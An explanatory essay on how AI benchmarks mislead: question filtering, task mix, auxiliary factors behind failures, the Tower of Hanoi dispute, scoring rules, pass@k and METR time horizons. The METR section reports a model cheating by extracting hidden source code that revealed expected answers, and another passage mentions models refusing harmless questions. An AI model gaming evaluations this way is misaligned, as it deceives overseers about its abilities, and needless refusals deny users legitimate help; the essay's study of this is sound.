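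Filtering can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each answer half the questions in a pool correctly, with no connection between which ones they get right. If an evaluator keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first model will score about zero on them and the second will still score 50%. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the effect smaller, but a model used for the filtering is still at a disadvantage to one that was not. The questions need not be hard for people. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), for example, consists of easy questions built from ones that some model had got wrong.

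The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as having failed. A small error rate among submissions can therefore become a large one in the finished test. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed the filter. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%, before the expert reviewers removed any.

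FutureHouse, a research laboratory, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists had made only a few atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse doubted that it counted as part of the Earth's matter, or even as a gas. Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, report lower rates from their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set and about 18% in a group of biology, chemistry and health questions. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but if all of the 15.4% were errors, a model that made no mistakes would score about 85%.

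Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs it without tools. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the original exam with tools. The rise from 8% is large, but part of it comes from the tools, and the filter had lowered the starting score.

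The makers still have a good reason to filter out easy questions, which do little to show differences between models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, notes that models now score above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, so those tests reveal little about the best systems. If ten models take a test, a question that five of them get right separates 25 pairs of models, one that nine get right separates 9 pairs, and one that all ten get right separates none.

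A question that every model fails does not separate them either. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. A filtered test becomes most useful some time after its release, when the better models can answer a good part of it, as they did here. It can then show which model is ahead and roughly how fast the field is moving. To learn what share of experts' questions a model can answer, an evaluator would need a sample of questions that were not selected because models had failed them.

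### Two measures of paid work

Romero and colleagues attribute some of the contradictory headlines about AI and human ability to the mix of tasks in each benchmark. Two tests of economically useful work gave an unusually clear example in autumn 2025. Results on OpenAI's GDPval suggested that the best model was close to matching experienced professionals, while results on the Remote Labor Index, from the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, suggested that AI agents could do almost none of the work freelancers do.

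For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) picked 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. They chose occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, such as lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, which typically took an expert about seven hours. Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set and five in the public part, so an occupation with few workers counts as much as one with millions.

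Most of the 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) are jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay through the platform Upwork. Many involve video, animation, audio, architecture or product design. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 chosen occupations | Freelance projects, mostly from Upwork |
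| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Success | Expert graders find the model's work as good as or better than a professional's | Graders find that a reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best result, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

The two results came out about a month apart, so progress in AI can explain little of the 45-point gap. The rules for success don't seem to explain most of it either. In both evaluations, the model's work is compared with a professional's, and a result of equal quality counts in the model's favour. Graders who imagine a paying client may well be stricter about a missing file or a clumsy finish, but they would have to be extremely strict to account for the difference between 47.6% and 2.5%.

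The tasks differ much more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which models can produce through text and code. An agent on a freelance animation project has to produce a video and check how it looks and sounds. Suppose that agents succeeded on 48% of the freelance projects that resemble GDPval tasks and failed all the others. If one project in twenty resembled GDPval tasks, they would score about 2.5% overall, and the mix of tasks alone would explain the gap. If the real share is larger, the greater length of the projects, the stricter standard or the difference between the agents must explain the rest of the gap.

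The choice of tasks, including their length, is therefore the most likely source of most of the gap. The two headline results are not enough to calculate its exact share. That would require the same agents to attempt both sets of tasks and the same graders to score all the work by one rule.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. Artificial Analysis now runs its own version on 220 tasks, with a panel of models as judges. It rates each model relative to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating it fixes at 1,600, instead of reporting the share of tasks on which the model matches a professional. Two GDPval figures can therefore measure different things even when the tasks are the same.

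## What a failed test shows

The best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of the projects. An agent that can't design a building will fail an architecture project, but so will one that produces a good design and saves it in a format the client can't open. Both get the same score, although only the first lacks the skill the client was paying for.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers often overlook this difference. Psychologists who test people are wary of misleading passes and failures alike. Researchers who test language models ask whether a model that passed had memorised the answers, but tend to assume that a model that failed could not do the task. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this imbalance comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphic bias, which is crediting a model with human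 qualities without adequate evidence.

They call this mistake auxiliary oversight. An auxiliary factor affects performance but is not part of the competence being tested, and an evaluator commits auxiliary oversight by ignoring the possibility that such a factor caused a failure. They count it as a form of anthropocentric bias, along with mechanistic chauvinism, which concerns how people interpret a model's successes.

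### Extra demands, limited computation and interference

Some tests require an ability besides the one the evaluator wants to measure. Millière and Rathkopf call this an auxiliary task demand. Their main example is a 2024 study in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. In one, they showed a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to answer 1 or 2 to say which was better English. In the other, they skipped the question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, counting the model as correct if the grammatical one was more probable.

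Models often scored higher when tested through their probabilities than through questions. Hu and Frank concluded that the questions also tested the ability to make explicit judgements about grammar. A small child can likewise say "every child has" without being able to judge which of two sentences is better English. Millière and Rathkopf agree, and give two conditions for such a claim. The extra demand must be genuine, meaning that it lowers performance, and auxiliary, meaning that it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on the purpose of the test. A teacher who wants a model to correct essays needs explicit judgements, so the lower score is the relevant one for her.

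A model can also fail because it has too little computation for the task itself, much as a student may fail to solve a problem mentally but succeed with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf call this a test-time computational bottleneck. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and theoretical work shows that it cannot solve many problems with sequential steps in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes. One 2025 study found that the same model scored higher on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could produce more reasoning text.

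Writing out steps might help for some other reason, so Millière and Rathkopf also ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", which makes no sense, and after more it favoured "glow sticks". This was only one sentence, but only the amount of computation changed between the two answers.

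In mechanistic interference, a model has learned a way to solve the problem but another process inside it interferes. Similarly, a bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language keep coming to mind. The evidence for models comes from small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network could form a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its results improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

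Someone could object that a method is just a fragile competence if other processes can override it. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the method and show that it works. Such a demonstration is strong evidence, but it is much harder to obtain for a large model than for a small network that only does clock arithmetic.

### Matching the conditions for people and models

Auxiliary factors can also distort a comparison with people. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The lawyers that the judge who the clerks admire trusts are late." To choose "are" over "is", a reader has to connect the verb with "lawyers", past two other nouns and two other verbs. People did better than the models.

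Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received the sentences with no introduction to the task. He repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, to stand in for the training. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen.

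The examples might have given the models a pattern to copy as well as explaining the task, but the people's training could have helped them in the same way, so this is no reason to withhold examples from the models alone. Lakretz's result accurately described what those models did without preparation, but it could not show that people were better at nested grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf conclude that people and models should face similar auxiliary demands, just as psychologists who compare species try to design tests that are fair to each. Identical materials do not guarantee similar demands, because a step that is trivial for a person may be hard for a model. The requirement applies only to comparisons, since under the conditional analysis an evaluator who tests a model on its own may choose the conditions that suit the model best.

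### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a team at Apple published a study of failure that soon reached the newspapers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used puzzles because a puzzle can be made harder without changing its rules, and because models may have seen the answers to standard mathematics tests. There were four:

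- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping. With n checkers of each colour this takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
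- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. A program checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to about zero. In River Crossing, most of them failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the full solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

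#### Room to answer and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus. He argued that the results came from the design of the test. He quoted a model's output that broke off partway through a Hanoi solution, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. He calculated that at about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most.

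By the same arithmetic, though, the 255 moves for 8 disks take only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Cutting an answer short would leave it incomplete, but would not explain an illegal move so early on.

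Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much stronger. A boat that holds k people can take N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Apple had marked models as failing on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve. No auxiliary factor is involved, since even a perfect reasoner would have failed. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved.

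Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. The models did so with very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared using tools to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, but Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether it could also carry the method out. The two sides were therefore partly measuring different constructs.

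#### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

A small, constant chance of error on each move can produce a sudden collapse that looks like the point at which a model stops understanding the puzzle. If one error spoils the answer, the chance of a perfect solution is p^L, where p is the accuracy per move and L is the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% accuracy per move | Solved at 99.9% |
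|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that knew the method perfectly but made one mistake per hundred moves would therefore solve most 5-disk puzzles and hardly any with 8 disks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to mere pattern matching. They overlook the effect of occasional mistakes, even though they give the same formula and note that it produces a sharp collapse.

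However, a constant rate of slips does not fit Apple's results exactly. If Claude went wrong about once in 50 moves, it would have solved only about half of the 5-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. With 10 disks it got past move 100 before its first error, but with 12 disks it made one before move 50. Errors must have become more frequent in the larger puzzles, and slips alone don't explain why.

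#### Later experiments

Several teams then removed possible obstacles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model see the new position after each move before choosing the next, so it did not have to keep track of the disks itself, but this did not delay the collapse in its performance.

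The results for River Crossing were different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It also took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and repeating this works for any number of pairs. But the solution takes 197 crossings, so a long list of moves was not enough to make the model fail. The hardest puzzle had only five pairs and a boat for three, and very few sequences of moves solve it.

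Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. If a fraction p of the answers is right and all the wrong ones agree, the right move wins a vote with a lead of k with probability

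1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the wrong move wins about once in a billion votes, so a million moves would almost certainly contain no error. Without the votes, the same model would make about a thousand errors.

Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. The individual moves of a large puzzle are therefore no harder than those of a small one, at least for a model that is given the strategy and the current position. This counts against reading the collapse Apple reported as an inability to reason through the steps. It does not show that the model could have solved the puzzle alone, because the researchers supplied the strategy, and software divided up the work and corrected the mistakes.

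The experiments used different models, so their results are not exactly comparable. Still, the method alone did not help Apple's models, and neither short answers nor a view of the position helped the models in the other two studies. Meyerson and colleagues combined all three with voting and succeeded. Perhaps the models faced several obstacles at once, so removing any one of them would have made little difference.

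Shojaee and colleagues were right that leading models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure in one answer, and that they failed long before they reached their output limits. Their results for River Crossing with six or more pairs were worthless, and Gemini's success on smaller puzzles suggests that the other River Crossing failures were specific to particular models. The inference from these failures to a fundamental barrier was never well supported.

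Somewhat newer models solved harder puzzles before failing. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, and GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of them, although most puzzles still had a level at which nearly every model failed. But they recorded a "collapse" whenever the checking program couldn't read an answer or the model didn't finish within its token budget, and they did not raise the budget for harder puzzles. Their design therefore has the same problem that Lawsen raised about Apple's.

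### When an auxiliary factor becomes an excuse

If any failure can be attributed to an auxiliary factor, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. The definition of competence in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* creates this risk. The preprint (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defined competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. The published version instead requires fair conditions, meaning conditions in which no auxiliary factor interferes. Someone defending a model could then treat every failure as proof that the conditions were unfair.

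People rarely abuse the idea in this way with a nervous student, because the teacher has other evidence. She has seen the student's homework, and can let the student try again in a quiet room. A claim about a model needs similar support, from something other than the failure it is supposed to explain:

1. The factor must be separate from the competence. This is Millière and Rathkopf's own condition, and the evaluator should apply it to the ability as she defined it before seeing the results.
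2. The same model should have trouble with the factor in other tasks, where the disputed competence plays no part.
3. Performance should recover when the evaluator removes the factor and leaves the rest of the task as hard as before. Help that gives away the answer does not count.
4. Failures should be more common where the factor is stronger, and rare where it is absent.

The claim that output limits explain models' failures in Tower of Hanoi is a good example of one that evidence can refute. If it were true, the models would have failed at 12 or 13 disks, but they failed at about 8. Lawsen's second version, in which the models misjudge their limits, is closer to an excuse because it could explain failure at any number of disks. It still implies that shorter answers should help, but they did not when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested them with Gemini.

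A claim about arithmetic was better supported in *Planning with Transformers* (2026), where researchers trained a model specifically to plan. The model solved 92% of Tower of Hanoi problems with 1 to 15 disks, and most of its failures involved arithmetic with numbers that were not in its training data. When the researchers handled the arithmetic separately, the failures disappeared. The model still had to do the planning, so this is good evidence that arithmetic had been the obstacle.

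Evidence from inside a model can also help, but Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find what looks like a relevant mechanism in a large network even when it contributes little to the output. Researchers would need to show that the model uses it. If an evaluator has removed every plausible obstacle, separately and together, and the model still fails, it is reasonable to conclude that it lacks the ability. That conclusion could be wrong, like any other in science, but anyone who suspects another obstacle now has to provide evidence for it.

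The dispute over analogies is a harder case. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem. In one kind, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar problems with the alphabet in a different order. In an alphabet beginning D, K, A, T, M, R, DKA would change to DKM and KAT to KAR. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

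Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also require counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without running code. A person can count by moving a finger along the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf use the case to show that a demand can be trivial for people but not for models, and say that counting could explain the gap.

Counting meets the first requirement, since someone can see that the last letter moves two places and still miscount. It partly meets the second, because separate research has found that language models have trouble counting. But two places is a very short count, so the evidence should come from the same models on counts of that length. The drop in scores doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that relied on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet would do worse with a new one, and so would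 a model that understood the analogy but miscounted.

To meet the third requirement, an evaluator could print a number beside each letter or let the model look up positions with code. The model would still have to work out the rule, so if its accuracy fully recovered, that would support Webb and colleagues' account. To meet the fourth, she could vary how far the last letter moves. If counting is the obstacle, errors should be rare when the answer is the next letter in the printed alphabet and more common when it is five letters away. If the model does just as badly with the next letter, counting is a poor explanation for its errors.

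## How good is good enough: scoring rules, pass marks and the cost of error

In Apple's puzzle study, one illegal move made a whole solution count as a failure. Evaluators often score other work in the same all-or-nothing way.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, such as the entries in a short set of accounts, and a model has the same probability of getting each step right, regardless of how it did on the others. As in the puzzles, small differences in that probability greatly change the chance of getting all 20 right.

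| Accuracy per step | Average share of steps right | Tasks with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

The score would rise by nine points from the top row to the bottom one if the grader gave a point for every correct entry, but from 12% to 82% if the grader accepted only perfect accounts.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Scoring rules are central to a long dispute about how abilities develop as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If so, a developer could test every model it had and still not foresee what the next one could do.

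In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jump might come from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose five models of increasing size add large numbers and get 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the digits right. If the sums have ten-digit answers and only a perfect answer counts, the same models score about 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. On a test of 100 questions, the first two could easily both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the larger models. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the general point that a score that behaves like *x* to the power *n* can make steady gains look like a leap, especially when researchers have only a few models to plot.

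A longer test would also reveal some of the early progress, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will eventually get something right. Schaeffer and his colleagues deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), finer measures, such as the probability that a model assigns to each correct token, improve smoothly and predictably with model size.

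One of the critics' two main replies is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, cites discontinuities in performance on modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks.

A smooth measure can also be the wrong measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) argues this for multiple-choice questions. The Brier score, a popular alternative to accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal ones, which are 100% for the right answer and 0% for the others. Lower is better. Suppose each question has four options and the right answers are spread evenly among them. A model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, and a model that always puts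 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model's answers depend on the questions.

Du and colleagues propose comparing models by pre-training loss instead of size. This loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token of ordinary text. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain threshold. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they concluded that this threshold remains even when continuous metrics are used.

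The question is still open, but it is narrower than it was in 2022. A jump under an all-or-nothing rule is weak evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the model, and an evaluator who wants a forecast should look for a finer measure before calling an ability unpredictable. Jumps that remain on suitable measures need another explanation. Even a jump that comes purely from the scoring rule can matter to a user, because someone who needs an exact sum has almost no use for a model that gets 60% of the digits right.

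### Once in many tries, or every time

An evaluator who runs a model several times on the same task has to decide how to combine the results. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, then

chance of at least one success in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of success on all *k* tries = *p*^*k*

Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k. A model with a 5% success rate scores about 92% on pass@50, while a model with a 90% success rate scores only 35% on pass^10, so the weaker model looks far better when the two are scored differently.

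Requiring at least one success in many attempts is a sensible standard when someone can easily recognise a success. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can discard 49 bad ones and keep the one that works. A patient given 50 different diagnoses has no such program, so how often the model is right is a more useful measure.

The 92% also assumes that every task has the same 5% chance. A model that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 5% on a single try, but it stays at 5% after 50 tries. Real models fall somewhere in between. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

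#### Whether training adds abilities

The choice of *k* matters in a dispute over reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with only a few tries at each problem, but the original models overtook them with many. This suggested that the training had only made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve.

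Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* how both results can hold at once. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of two problems on a single try, and training changes that chance to 90% for one and zero for the other. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 20% to 45%. With 50 tries at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one.

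Wang and colleagues nevertheless think that training can add abilities. They invented problems in four unfamiliar systems of algebra, one based on a Rubik's Cube, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. They trained small open models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60%.

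Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the 20-step task. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time. It now solves problems that had seemed out of reach, although it has only become better at steps it could already do.

Whether that counts as a new ability depends on the pass mark. Wang and colleagues count a model as unable to solve a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate reasonably compatible with 128 failures in a row. They count it as able at 12.5% or more, an average of one success in eight tries. But a model with a 0.24% success rate would have a nearly three in four chance of failing all 128 tries, and a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000. An evaluator with that larger budget could say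 the ability had been there all along. The two sides disagree more about how rare a success can be and still count than about what training does. For anyone using the model, a rise from almost never succeeding to succeeding 60% of the time is a large change under either description.

The training also made some of the Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations they had previously mastered. An evaluator who saw only their higher overall scores would have missed this decline.

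#### Easy questions, sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied the stricter standard to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details like names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model given four tries at each question in a group would be right all 16 times.

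The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed only 86% of the groups under the stricter rule. The rule also widened the differences between models.

| | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Astra's lead grows from under 7 points to 29. Both models still did much better than they would have if every answer had carried the same independent risk of error, in which case Astra would have passed about 70% of the groups and Opus about 23%. Their errors were concentrated on certain questions, and a model that failed a group usually got just one of its four questions wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only on some tries.

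Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures on these tasks, since the models were almost certain to get at least one of the 16 answers right. But one in 16 is a very low pass mark, which a model guessing at random among four possible answers would reach 99% of the time. The effect of extra reasoning is better evidence that the models had the abilities. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 had more room to reason, its score under the strict rule rose from 35% to 68%. Reasoning helped much less with images, which accounted for most of the errors, so some of those failures may well reflect a real gap in perception.

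Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that models had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how models do on everyday questions. They count a refusal as a failure because they think a model should not refuse harmless questions. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise Opus 5.5's score from 63% to 67%. People answered the first question of each group correctly 91% of the time, but each person answered only once, so nobody knows how people would do under the 16-answer rule.

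### METR's time horizon

METR builds the required reliability into its best-known measure. It first estimates how long each task in a large collection, mostly of software work, takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time.
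- *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes much faster than a person would.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that passed on METR's figures. Both numbers come from the same curve, so a journalist could accurately report either that GPT-5 handled tasks of over two hours or that it handled tasks of under half an hour. If the curve held at the extreme, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

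*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would correspond to about five hours at 80%.

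The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

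A horizon also depends on which runs count as successes. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating. An evaluator could reasonably count these runs as failures because the model did not do the task as set, or exclude them because they show little about whether it could have done so.

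*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons of this kind greatly overstate what models do in practice. Naam compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon he derived for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. He inferred the benchmark estimates from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. But OpenAI's own report also suggests that the horizons are too long. In October 2026, its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon at a few hours at most, far below 27 hours.

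METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end, whereas a researcher's request at OpenAI may depend on earlier conversations or unwritten knowledge, and may turn out to be impossible. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of a professional's work.

### Code that passes the tests and code that people would accept

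Automatic tests cover only what their writers thought to check. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then read the passing code and judged that none of it was ready to use without changes. The main program often worked, but the documentation was thin, the model's own tests were incomplete, or the code was hard to maintain.

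A larger comparison in 2026 gave a less severe result. METR asked people who maintain open-source projects to review solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting some good human code. The models had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, as human programmers normally would, so METR did not treat the result as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities.

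Someone judging whether a model can program could therefore cite a success rate of either 38% or zero for the same work. The 38% figure is relevant to someone who wants a draft, and the zero to someone who wants finished code.

The gap between the two standards may also distort judgements of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers can use the same checks to train their models, so progress there may not extend to work that is harder to score. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, but staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

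### The cost of a wrong verdict

A list of scores doesn't determine whether 50%, 80% or 99% is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that every scientist faces a version of this problem. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's examples, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

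Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In work published from 2000 onwards, Heather Douglas showed that this risk arises well before researchers decide whether to accept a hypothesis. One of her cases was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists had to classify slides of liver tissue, some of them borderline. Calling all the borderline slides cancerous would make dioxins look more dangerous, and calling them all healthy would make dioxins look safer, so even the data depended on which mistake the researchers were more anxious to avoid.

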